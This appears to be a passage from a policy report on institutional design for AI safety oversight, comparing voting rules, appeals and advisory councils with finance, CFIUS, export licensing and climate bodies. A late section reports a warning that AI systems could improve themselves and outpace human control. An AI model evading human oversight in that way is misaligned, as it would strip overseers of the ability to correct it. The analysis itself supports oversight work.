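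Finance ministers want banks to lend, particularly before an election, and the International Monetary Fund has argued that giving central banks a prominent role helps protect such decisions from political interference. An older study of 39 countries, which Edge and Liang describe, found some evidence that countries responded faster to credit booms when the central bank was in charge or chaired the committee. However, countries where economic ministries could set the buffer used it more than other countries did, which suggests that these ministries don't always weaken caution.

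The result depends on very few countries, though. Committees set the buffer in two countries, and finance ministries or governments set it in four. Edge and Liang combined the six for their analysis, so their results cannot show what finance ministries do on their own. If one of the six had decided differently, the share of the group using the buffer would have changed by 17 percentage points.

Edge and Liang explain the difference mainly by the bodies' existing routines, not by economic outlook. Bank regulators were used to examining banks one at a time and may have treated the new tool as a minor addition to that work. A ministry or committee with a new responsibility had to set up a new process for watching the whole financial system. A government that gives AI safety to an established regulator may likewise find that the regulator carries on with the work it already knows.

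Finance ministries also have a reason for caution that technology ministries lack, because they often have to find the money to rescue failed banks. MeitY would not have to pay for a damaged water plant or treat the people who fell ill. The study therefore gives some reason to expect caution from ministries that would bear the cost of a failure. It is much less reassuring about a ministry whose job is to promote the industry it oversees. The bank regulators in the study's comparison group did not have that job either.

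By this reasoning, the finance ministry's two members in India's group may be more open to a safety concern than MeitY's three. But they still have a weaker interest in AI accidents than in bank failures, because much of the damage from an accident would fall on companies and the public rather than the budget.

A finance ministry can also make an unpopular precaution easier to defend. In earlier work, Edge and Liang concluded that countries gave finance ministries prominent roles partly to make such measures more politically legitimate. Holding back a popular AI model would need similar support. A finance minister who told the public that the delay was worthwhile would be more persuasive than a safety official, whom people expect to ask for delays.

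### Officials, experts and industry members

India's group takes its technical advice from a second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives it six members, with MeitY's Secretary as chair. The academic members are B. Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, who also led the drafting of the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry bodies: Nasscom, for software and IT services companies; MAIT, for hardware manufacturers; and the Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom set up to work on data protection and cyber security.

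The Guidelines had suggested a different mix, with experience in law, public administration, national security and law enforcement as well as engineering. Neither of the two named academics covers the non-engineering fields, although an industry body could send a lawyer. The committee's role is to turn technical and policy issues into "actionable insights" for the main group, according to an official release in Business Standard's *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory on India's AI governance* (2026). Because the Secretary chairs the expert committee and convenes the ministers' group, an expert who thinks MeitY is wrong has to persuade its most senior civil servant first, or find another way to reach the ministers.

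Officials know what the law allows, how long a decision takes and what ministers will accept. They answer to those ministers, who can influence their next posting. Few can judge a model test themselves. In finance, Edge and Liang (2017) argued that measures such as the buffer may need central banks' analytical skills and governments' political judgement as well as regulators' expertise. India's group has plenty of political judgement but no regulators, and it must get most of its knowledge of AI systems from outside.

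Academics can supply some of that knowledge. Ravindran could ask how the testers of the water plant model measured its hacking ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A professor's salary and reputation also depend less on the minister's approval than an official's do. But MeitY appointed both academics, and its programmes pay for work in their field. PIB reported that IndiaAI and a related skills programme support 500 doctoral students. A professor who hopes to train some of them may hesitate to embarrass the ministry.

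Industry members can know things nobody else on the committee does. In the water plant case, people in the industry could best judge whether six weeks was long enough to fix the model and what the delay would cost customers. But industry members answer to the companies that fund their associations, and those companies have different interests. Nasscom's members use AI as well as build it, and the Survey warned that AI could hollow out the IT services business many of them depend on. The Data Security Council might well argue for a delay if a model threatened its members' networks. No organisation representing workers, patients or water users has a seat on either body.

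Conflict-of-interest rules cover some of these members but not others. India's civil service conduct rules restrict gifts and outside work for officials, but they do not cover an industry association's delegate. The expert committee's memorandum has no conflict-of-interest clause, so it does not require members to declare shares, research grants or consulting work, or to leave the room when an item affects a company that pays them.

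A simple rule of that kind would suit the academics. A professor who advises one developer can declare it and stay out of the discussion of that developer's model. The rule would not work for the industry bodies, which have seats because they have an interest. Nasscom's representative would have to leave for almost every item. The committee could instead hear industry representatives as witnesses, question them about costs and timetables, and leave the drafting of its advice to members with no commercial stake.

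That would require more than two independent members. The strongest financial stability committees in Edge and Liang's data were significantly more likely than the others to have independent members. Both the strongest and the weakest committees tended to be in richer countries with a stronger rule of law, so those two factors alone do not explain why some governments built committees that could act.

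## Voting rules, vetoes and appeals

The strongest financial stability committees shared four features, including a voting process. Voting rules matter because the same votes can produce opposite results under different rules. Suppose eight of ten ministers would let the company in the water plant example release its model on schedule, and two would make it wait. The model comes out if it takes a majority to stop a release, but the company has to wait if it takes everyone's consent to approve one.

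### Four rules and their defaults

Under majority voting, a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass, so its wording determines what happens in a tie. If ten members split five to five, a release goes ahead if the proposal was to stop it, but not if the proposal was to approve it.

Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity, because a member who is absent or hasn't read the papers counts as agreeing. A veto lets one member block a proposal. A government can give it to a single member and limit it to one kind of decision, such as approving a release, so that the technology ministry could not use the same power to block a precaution. An escalation right lets a member take the question to a higher authority.

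| Rule | If companies may release unless the committee stops them | If companies must wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten | Six members must vote to stop | Six members must vote to approve |
| Consensus | One member can prevent a stop | One member can prevent a release |
| Veto for a safety member | Of no use, since there is no approval to veto | The safety member can prevent a release |
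| Escalation right | The model may be out before anyone hears the appeal | The model waits for the appeal |

The official in the water plant example has sixteen days, so an appeal that takes three weeks helps her only if the company has to wait for the answer.

### A hundred AI systems

A hypothetical committee of ten reviews 100 AI systems, of which five are dangerous and 95 are sound. The two members responsible for safety object to four of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, to ten of the sound ones. The other eight never object first.

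If stopping a system needs a majority, the safety members have to win over at least four colleagues. If they manage this for half of their correct objections and a tenth of their mistaken ones, the committee stops two dangerous systems and one sound one. If approval needs unanimity, every objection succeeds, and the committee stops four dangerous systems and ten sound ones. If the objections go to a head of government, a leader who upholds three-quarters of the correct ones and a fifth of the mistaken ones would stop three dangerous systems and two sound ones.

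Suppose stopping a sound system does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does *r* units. Majority voting releases three dangerous systems and stops one sound one, so its total harm is 3*r* + 1. The total is 2*r* + 2 with the appeal and *r* + 10 with unanimity.

| Rule | Dangerous systems stopped | Sound systems stopped | Total cost if *r* = 3 | Total cost if *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
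| Majority needed to stop | 2 of 5 | 1 of 95 | 10 | 61 |
| Appeal to head of government | 3 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 8 | 42 |
| Unanimity needed to approve | 4 of 5 | 10 of 95 | 13 | 30 |

Majority voting leads to the smallest losses of the three if *r* is below 1, the appeal if it is between 1 and 8, and unanimity if it is above 8. If *r* is below 0.5, releasing everything would lead to smaller losses than using the committee, and if it is above 85, releasing nothing would.

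Few people would set *r* below 8 for a model that can break into a water plant, but many would for a model that recommends films. A government could therefore require unanimity for a short list of dangerous capabilities and use majority voting for everything else.

None of the rules stops the fifth dangerous system, because neither safety member noticed it. The example also assumes that members object equally often under every rule, which is unlikely. A member who can block a product alone will come under pressure from the company and from colleagues, and may save objections for the worst cases. Appeals would also add to the work of the head of government, who would have to hear 14 for every 100 systems.

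### Foreign investment in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether foreign takeovers and some smaller investments threaten national security. Mondaq's *Treasury Releases 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* explains that the Treasury chairs the committee under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Treasury generally welcomes foreign investment, so CFIUS, like many AI committees, has a chair with an interest in promoting the activity the committee reviews. But CFIUS's procedure makes it hard for the chair to approve a deal without scrutiny.

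The Treasury leads each case jointly with a department that knows the field, such as Defense when the case involves a weapons supplier. The director of national intelligence analyses the threat separately. By law, the director has no vote and takes no part in the policy decision, so the analysis does not have to support what the members want to do.

The first review lasts up to 45 days. Any voting member who believes that a deal poses an unresolved security threat can force an investigation of up to 45 more days. To clear a deal, the Treasury and the co-lead agency must certify to Congress that no security concerns remain unresolved. Only the President can prohibit a deal. If the members can't agree on whether to recommend blocking a deal, they must refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide.

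A divided committee therefore cannot approve a deal by default, but the result then depends heavily on who is president. In December 2024 the committee told President Biden that it could not agree on Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel. He blocked the bid in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it with conditions that June.

Presidents rarely have to decide CFIUS cases. CFIUS examined 325 transactions in 2024 (Mondaq, *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*) and 347 in 2025 (Steptoe, *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*). Presidents made four decisions over those two years (Kirkland & Ellis, *CFIUS at 50*, 2026), or fewer than one for every 160 transactions. But investigations are routine, and in 2025 CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 deals for which the parties filed a full notice.

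The committee also influences deals without a presidential decision. Kirkland & Ellis reports that it imposed conditions in 12 percent of notices in 2025, and that more companies withdrew or abandoned their deals. A company that expects a refusal has good reason to give up first, so counting refusals understates how many deals the committee stops.

Most companies can legally complete a deal without asking CFIUS first. Many ask anyway because CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes. A buyer without clearance could have to sell the business years later. The wait for clearance can be long. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a legal commentary, reports that three lapses in government funding stopped the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days in the period it covers, although clearance times stayed within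 historic averages.

A government could try the same approach with AI by keeping the right to withdraw any model it had not cleared. This would work reasonably well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would fail for one that anybody can download. Although a government can make a buyer sell a steel company, it cannot collect every copy of a model.

### Export licences

American companies need a licence to export many products with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and consults the departments of Defense, Energy and State. Commerce also represents American business, so its position is much like that of a technology ministry that leads an AI committee.

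The other departments can appeal three times. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* sets a time limit for every step:

| Step | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
| Advice from other departments | Each makes a recommendation | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of assistant secretaries | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
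| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of Cabinet-level members | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President | 5 to appeal |

The limits add up to 90 days, and BIS must settle the application or send it to the President within that time. Some delays don't count toward the 90 days, such as waiting for the exporter to answer questions.

The company cannot ship until it has its licence, so an appeal delays the export. BIS treats a department as having no objection if it does not send its recommendation, with legal reasons, within 30 days. A department that wants a refusal must cite both the statute and the regulation that justify it. An AI safety institute would find this difficult if it discovered a danger that no regulation yet covered.

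Each appeal also needs a senior sponsor. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the department head must sign the next two. This keeps trivial disputes away from busy people, but it would also keep out the tester in the water plant example unless a minister took up her case.

### A chair who decides alone

In most cases, the Operating Committee's chair, a civil servant, hears the four departments and then decides without a vote. Mi-Yong Kim, who held the post from 2015 to 2021, defends this arrangement in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. She likens the chair to a judge who applies written policy to the facts and keeps any one department from dominating. She writes that the vast majority of decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations.

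An older audit largely supports her. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (1999) found that only about 5 percent of the chair's decisions went against the majority, and that departments appealed nearly all of those. But the Justice Department and the National Security Agency worried that the chair was under pressure to put trade first when companies wanted to export encryption. The chair had told them that when she wrote a decision in the passive voice ("It has been decided"), her managers might have told her what to decide.

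Her managers denied telling her how to vote but said they had sometimes given her guidance on policy. The inspectors examined six cases that the National Security Agency had questioned and found nothing wrong with them. They attributed the committee's success mainly to this chair's willingness to be objective. The next chair might be less willing, and nothing in the rules would compensate for that.

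The interagency committee's decisions without consensus rose by 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to a House committee report summarised in Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*. That figure doesn't show what share of decisions lacked consensus, since a rise from five cases to eight would also be 60 percent. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), the sponsor of a reform bill wrongly told the House it meant that the interagency committee had ignored everybody else's objections 60 percent of the time.

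The House passed a bill in March 2024 that would have required a majority vote on exports to China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo. If there was no majority, the chair would have decided. Commerce holds the chair, so with four departments voting, it could still have won with one ally, because a two-two tie would have left the decision to the chair. The regulation, last updated in January 2025, still leaves most decisions to the chair.

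### How often departments appeal

The inspector general's audit and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* show how many disputes went to each level:

| | Fiscal 1991 | Fiscal 1998 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 33,118 | 10,696 | 37,943 |
| Reached the Operating Committee | 169 | 766 | 614 |
| Went on to the Advisory Committee | 89 | 34 | 45 |
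| Went on to the Review Board | 20 | 0 | Not given |

In 2023, about one application in 60 led to a dispute that reached the Operating Committee, and about one in 840 went beyond it. The Review Board has had little to do since 1991. When a department appealed to it in 1997, the board never met, and the lower committee's majority decision stood.

The inspectors took the small number of later appeals as a sign that the process worked well, and some evidence supports this. They examined 26 disputed cases from 1998, and the Operating Committee had approved 20 of them with conditions. Defense had voted to refuse 14 of those 20 but appealed only two. Departments that opposed a licence but didn't appeal often helped write its conditions, so the possibility of an appeal probably gave them something to bargain with.

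But departments may also make few appeals because they expect to lose. Of 70 appeals to the Advisory Committee between February 1997 and February 1999, only six overturned the chair's decision. If a head of government overturned a committee's decisions at the same rate, about one of the 14 objections in the worked example would succeed. The comparison is rough because the Advisory Committee sometimes tightened or revised conditions without overturning the decision.

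Conditions that a department secures in committee can also be changed or removed later. In 1999 the inspectors found licensing officers at Commerce changing or deleting conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported a similar problem. Defense told GAO that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences. BIS acknowledged five and said that the conditions were redundant or did not apply. Defense found out only when it looked up old licences while reviewing new ones. If an AI committee allowed a release on condition that the developer fixed a fault, the safety institute would need to see the final text of the approval and have some way to check that the fault had been fixed.

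GAO also found that department officials sometimes recommended refusing a licence because a formal dispute would give them information that BIS had not made readily available. The officials admitted that this wasted time. Some disputes therefore reflect poor access to information more than real disagreement, and a safety institute that could see a developer's test results from the start would need fewer disputes.

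Departments can influence decisions without appealing them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1989) found that Commerce and Defense agreed on 90 percent of 10,380 licensing actions, but that Commerce had changed 36 percent of its initial decisions because of Defense's advice.

### Delay

The strict deadlines date from the 1990s. In the 1970s some export licences needed the consent of every agency consulted, according to GAO's *Administration of U.S. Export Licensing Should Be Consolidated* (1978). The government issued 50,737 licences in 1977, and 1,291 of them took 90 days or more to approve. That was a small share, but the number of such cases had risen by about half in a year. GAO also complained that so many agencies shared authority that the public could hold nobody accountable.

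The average application took 38 days in fiscal 2023 and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, 62 days in 2025. A 43-day government shutdown explains part of the increase, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. Managers also told licensing officers in early 2025 to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The rules let departments appeal a bad decision but did not stop officials from putting off decisions altogether.

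Results can also change sharply while the procedure stays the same. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to export to companies on the BIS trade blacklist, while BIS says it granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The rate fell from about 44 a month to fewer than two. BIS was contrasting itself with its predecessors, and companies may have stopped applying. Still, a drop of this size suggests that the President's preferences can matter more than how the committees vote.

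### A list that is easier to join than to leave

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that generally cannot receive controlled American products without a licence. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, adding an entry takes a majority vote, while removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote.

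The same departments also keep a list of trusted foreign companies, called validated end-users, which can receive certain products without a separate licence for each shipment. The voting rule for this list is reversed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a company and a majority to remove one. In both cases, restricting exports takes fewer votes than allowing them.

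These rules would suit an AI committee that kept a list of models under special restrictions. The technology minister could not block a listing that a majority supported, but the interior minister could veto a model's removal. The official in the water plant example would need a majority vote only to add the model, not to keep it on the list.

A department that loses a vote on removing a company from the Entity List can appeal to the same higher bodies that settle licence disputes, where a majority is enough. This limits how long one department can block a removal, but the voting rule still favours growth in the list. The list had more than 2,600 entries by the end of fiscal 2023, after 465 additions that year. The committee therefore has to review it regularly, and an AI committee would need to do the same.

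The Entity List procedure also limits the chair's control of the agenda. Any member can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone. If there is no majority by the deadline, the proposal goes to the next level of review. For other export rules, Commerce has more control over what officials draft. Jim Baird, a congressman from Indiana, sought to change this in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let State, Defense or Energy submit a draft rule to the Review Board, where a simple majority could require Commerce to begin work on it.

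### The EU's AI Board

The EU's AI Act set up a European Artificial Intelligence Board with one representative from each of the 27 member states, one of whom chairs it. The European Commission's AI Office attends without a vote, but provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Act requires a two-thirds majority, or 18 states, to adopt the Board's rules of procedure, and leaves the details of other votes to those rules.

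The Board only advises, so its votes have limited consequences. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model and fine it for refusing. A small country worried about a model has the same vote as Germany, but the Board couldn't stop the release even if that country won the vote.

For some detailed rules under the Act, the Commission needs the support of a separate committee of member states. This committee votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against a draft, the Commission can often adopt it anyway. But if the draft concerns the protection of human health or safety, the Commission must first revise it or take it to an appeal committee.

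An appeal delays the draft decision, which protects people if the draft would allow a dangerous product but leaves them exposed if it would impose a precaution. Appeals also do not always resolve the disagreement. EU member states have repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority on genetically modified crops, even on appeal, and the Commission has then authorised the crops itself.

### Economic review at the White House

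American economic policy has the kind of compulsory review that AI safety lacks. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to send significant draft regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. A rule is significant if, for example, it could affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. Agencies must compare the costs and benefits of the largest rules in detail.

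The agency generally can't publish the rule until OIRA finishes its review or the review period ends. OIRA has up to 90 days, which can be extended, and it can return a draft to the agency with written reasons. If the agency and OIRA can't settle a dispute, the President or Vice President decides. Reviews have not always met the deadline. In a 2013 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Curtis Copeland found that the average review had grown from about 50 days before 2012 to 140 days in the first half of 2013.

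In February 2025 President Trump extended White House review to independent regulators, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. These regulators include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to separate the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. The White House must now review the commission's significant safety rules before they can take effect.

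OIRA reviews what agencies propose to do, so an agency that decides against a safety rule usually has nothing to submit. For example, an agency would need OIRA's clearance to make AI developers wait six weeks before releasing a model, but could let them release it immediately without anyone's approval. When OIRA does review a safety rule, it is supposed to count benefits to health and safety as well as costs, so a good rule should pass.

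### A compulsory safety review

An equivalent for AI safety would have to block a government decision or a company's release until the review was over. A president or prime minister could quickly impose this on most of the government's own decisions, such as using an AI system in hospitals or subsidising a developer, because the departments already answer to them. Blocking a private company's release is harder because the government needs a legal power to do it, and the US order of June 2026 leaves developers free to refuse its tests.

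The government would also have to define which decisions need a review. OIRA can use a dollar threshold because agencies can estimate what a rule will cost. Nobody can put a reliable price on the danger from a new model, so the trigger would have to be something testers can measure, such as whether the model can break into a protected network without human help. If the trigger is too broad, the office will spend its time on safe systems and delay many of them. The worked example suggests reserving compulsory approval for cases in which a dangerous release would do many times more harm than a mistaken delay.

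Finally, the rules have to say what happens if the office misses its deadline. Under the White House order, the agency may then publish, and in export licensing, a department that does not respond counts as having no objection. If an AI safety review worked like this, an overworked office could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. If the company instead had to wait for an answer, officials who feared blame could avoid ever giving one.

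CFIUS offers a better template for the hardest cases. Senior officials would have to certify that they had no unresolved safety concerns before clearing a model. If they could not agree by the deadline, the head of government would have 15 days to decide, and the company would have to wait for the decision. In the water plant case, this would prevent the technology ministry from prevailing by keeping the finding off the agenda until the model was released. It would not guarantee a cautious decision, as the two presidents' treatment of US Steel shows.

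## Independent advice and the duty to answer it

Voting rules and rights of appeal help only with risks that committee members have heard about, and the lead ministry's officials can leave a finding out of the committee's papers without writing anything untrue.

A set of accurate papers can mislead a committee if it leaves out bad results. Suppose companies plan to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a safety institute has time to test 60. It finds six dangerous models and 54 safe ones. The technology ministry includes the 54 good results in the committee's papers and omits the six bad ones, so the committee has no result for 46 models. A minister who assumes that nobody tested those 46 will estimate that 10 percent of them are dangerous, but the actual share is 10 of 46, or about 22 percent.

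The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that hiding bad news fails if the audience knows that somebody has the information, because people then assume the worst. Ministers would therefore learn a lot from a list of the models the institute had tested, even without the results, because they would see that six were missing from the papers and could ask why.

### Who writes the advice

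The lead ministry knows the law, the industry and the consequences of a delay, but it has a policy to defend. A testing body inside government knows the model better than anyone else outside the company, but it usually depends on the same ministers for its budget, and often for its access to the committee. Members of an independent council can criticise the policy in public, though they rely on information from others and usually report only once or twice a year.

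In the water plant case, an independent council would probably be the last to hear of the finding. It is better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether the government tests enough models or acts on the results. How a council is set up also matters more than what it is called. India's expert committee includes professors, but the technology ministry's most senior civil servant chairs it, so the ministry also has a say in its advice.

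### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Governments have used independent councils longest in climate policy. Britain created its Climate Change Committee through the Climate Change Act of 2008. The committee has a chair and five to eight other members, mostly scientists and economists, and its own staff. Ministers of the British government and of the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint the members, so the committee's independence comes mainly from the Act, which sets what it must report on and when, and requires it to report to Parliament as well as to ministers.

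The Act limits emissions over five-year periods called carbon budgets, which the government sets about twelve years ahead. The committee recommends a level for each budget. Ministers can choose a different level, but they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports on the country's progress every June, and the government must answer its points by mid-October. Together these rules create a duty to respond, which legally requires the government to answer advice publicly within a set time and give reasons for rejecting it.

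For *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, and its influence grew over time. It influenced debates on carbon budgets, which are its statutory job, as well as on energy policy and spending on flood defences. Politicians used its figures to hold the government to account and to argue for more ambitious policy. Averchenkova and colleagues found little evidence that politicians distorted the analysis for party purposes, or that ministers used it only to justify decisions they had already made.

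The study measures what people said in Parliament, and a minister can quote the committee in a debate and then ignore its advice. Some of the growth may also reflect rising interest in climate change. The data end in 2018, when the main parties still supported the Act. The Conservative leader has since promised to repeal it.

A council's influence also depends on the political system around it. The ScienceBrief research review *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* concluded that councils are more likely to influence policy if they are independent of short-term electoral politics. But Denmark made its climate commitments credible through agreements between political parties, and researchers thought its council had little influence.

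### How often ministers accept the advice

Governments set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended, but accepted much less of its detailed advice. Harriet Dudley and three colleagues examined the government's responses to the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020. The government accepted 23 percent of the recommendations, and only 2 percent in full, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. One likely reason is that most of the cost of meeting a carbon budget falls on later governments, while the cost of insulating homes next year falls mostly on the current one.

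In the same study, governments were nearly five times more likely to accept a recommendation on adapting to climate change if the committee had made it before. On cutting emissions, they were over four times more likely to accept a recommendation that involved several policy areas. The second finding is surprising, because negative coordination should give more ministries a reason to object to such a recommendation. Perhaps ministers agree easily to a recommendation when no single ministry has to pay for it. The study does not show how far governments carried out the recommendations they accepted.

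Accepted recommendations also tended to be short and clear, and to ask a specific person or body for one action. The official in the water plant example would do better to write "the technology minister should ask the company to wait six weeks" than to describe the cyber risk at length. She cannot rely on repeating her advice, because that takes years.

The researchers could produce these figures only because the government had to reply to the committee. Without the written responses, they would have struggled to tell which recommendations ministers had accepted.

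### Germany's duty to act

British ministers only have to reply to independent advice, but from 2019 to 2024 a German ministry that missed its climate target had to act. Each spring the Council of Experts on Climate Change, whose five members the government appoints, had a month to check the official emissions figures for the previous year. If a sector such as transport had exceeded its yearly limit under the climate law of December 2019, the responsible ministry had three months to submit a programme to bring it back on course. The council then checked whether the promised savings were realistic before the cabinet decided.

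In 2021 transport exceeded its limit by about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The transport minister, Volker Wissing, submitted a programme in July 2022. A month later the council concluded that the programme was too inadequate to be worth examining in detail. Its measures would save about 14 million tonnes by 2030, but transport was on course to exceed its limits by a total of 261 million.

The council could not make Wissing write a better programme. Transport missed its limit again in 2022, and environmental groups went to court. In November 2023 a Berlin court ruled that the government had to adopt programmes for transport and buildings, but the coalition had already agreed to change the law. While parliament was considering the change, Wissing warned that the old rules might force him to ban driving at weekends.

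The amended law took effect in July 2024 and removed the duty on individual ministries. The council now assesses projected emissions for all sectors together. The government as a whole must act only if the council finds, two years in a row, that the country is on course to exceed its total emissions limit for the period up to 2030.

The change had a reasonable justification. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a power station, so power companies can cut more and drivers less if that is cheaper. Yearly deadlines also favour quick measures over better ones that take longer, such as building railways. But the change also means that no minister has to answer for a sector that falls behind.

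This justification is much weaker for AI. Careful use of AI in hospitals does not make up for a model that can break into a water plant, so there is good reason for an AI law to name the minister who must act on a warning. But the German duty also relied on a number that anyone could check, and few AI dangers can be measured as easily as emissions.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

No British law obliges ministers to answer the AI Security Institute, but its letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham got a quick response. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", they wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They saw no reliable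 evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Governments may also get little notice, because signs of this self-improvement may appear only once it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The day it was published, he announced the AI Cabinet Committee and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact", which would include a commitment to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, so the people who gave the warning will also help write the response.

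Some of what happened that week had causes other than the letter. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. King Charles and several AI companies set out principles for human-centred AI on 4 December (*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, The Straits Times, 2026), but Burnham had already mentioned the event on 30 November. The cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was also recent. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a Press Association report published by Nation.Cymru. One commentator quoted by The Week thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham's attention.

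The letter's clearest effect was to inform Parliament and the public. That depended on Burnham, who agreed with the warning and wanted people to hear it. He might have been slower to publish a letter that criticised his own growth policy. The passages he read out to MPs contained warnings but no recommendations, so it will be harder to judge later whether he followed the advice.

### Formal advice in the EU and the United States

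Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also send one if it thinks a model belongs in the "systemic risk" category, which brings stricter duties for the developer. The panel must include facts and reasons in the alert. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and it must tell the AI Board about any such measures.

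Under the Act, the Commission "may" do these things, so it can also do nothing, and it does not have to publish a reason. Still, the alert has an advantage over an ordinary report because it concerns a particular model and goes to an office with the power to investigate. The Commission would therefore find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned it.

According to Stan, the risk report that the US Super Intelligence Force commissioned from the President's science advisers will also cover critical infrastructure and "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military uses. The report will have the most influence if it arrives well before the group's deadline of 12 February 2027.

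The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 may oblige the President to answer the report. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the Act gives the President or his delegate a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do, or why he will do nothing. This would apply only if the advice comes from such a committee and is public. Companies could also release several new AI models before the answer was due.

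### Four conditions for advice to count

Advice is more likely to influence decisions if the adviser has access to the AI systems, secure staff and funding, and freedom to publish, and if someone is required to respond to it.

| | Climate Change Committee | Germany's expert council | AI Security Institute | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Official emissions figures | Official emissions figures | Models, if companies agree | Can ask the Commission to request information |
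| Freedom to publish | Reports to Parliament by law | Publishes its assessments | Publishes some results and withholds others | Sends alerts to the AI Office |
| Who must answer | The government, by mid-October | The government, after two bad findings in a row | Nobody | Nobody, though the Commission may act |

Climate advisers seldom struggle to get data, because governments publish emissions figures every year, but AI advisers rely much more on AI companies for access. When the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, the Cabinet Office replied that the company and the institute still worked closely together, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

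Testing finished models would not be enough to track the danger described in the letter, because that danger arises inside companies while they develop new models. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that leading developers do not systematically report how much of their research AI carries out, or how much computing power they give to experiments that AI directs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would put independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under such a law, the institute would depend less on each company's goodwill.

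A government can also weaken an adviser without changing its legal powers. Research Professional News' *Climate change advice under threat* (2018) reported a warning from Averchenkova and colleagues that lost funding and delays in recruiting experts could undermine the Climate Change Committee's work. From 2023 the committee went about two years without a permanent chair. It kept publishing critical reports, partly because the Act still required it to report.

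Individual advisers can have divided loyalties too. While Jade Leung worked for both the institute and the Prime Minister, she also reported to the technology secretary, and her job as adviser included helping Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). An adviser's later jobs can also matter. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Commons committee told the AI minister of a concern that Matt Clifford, another former adviser to a Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role. Nothing suggests that either person gave slanted advice, but the public has more reason to trust advisers whose next job does not depend on the industry or on a minister.

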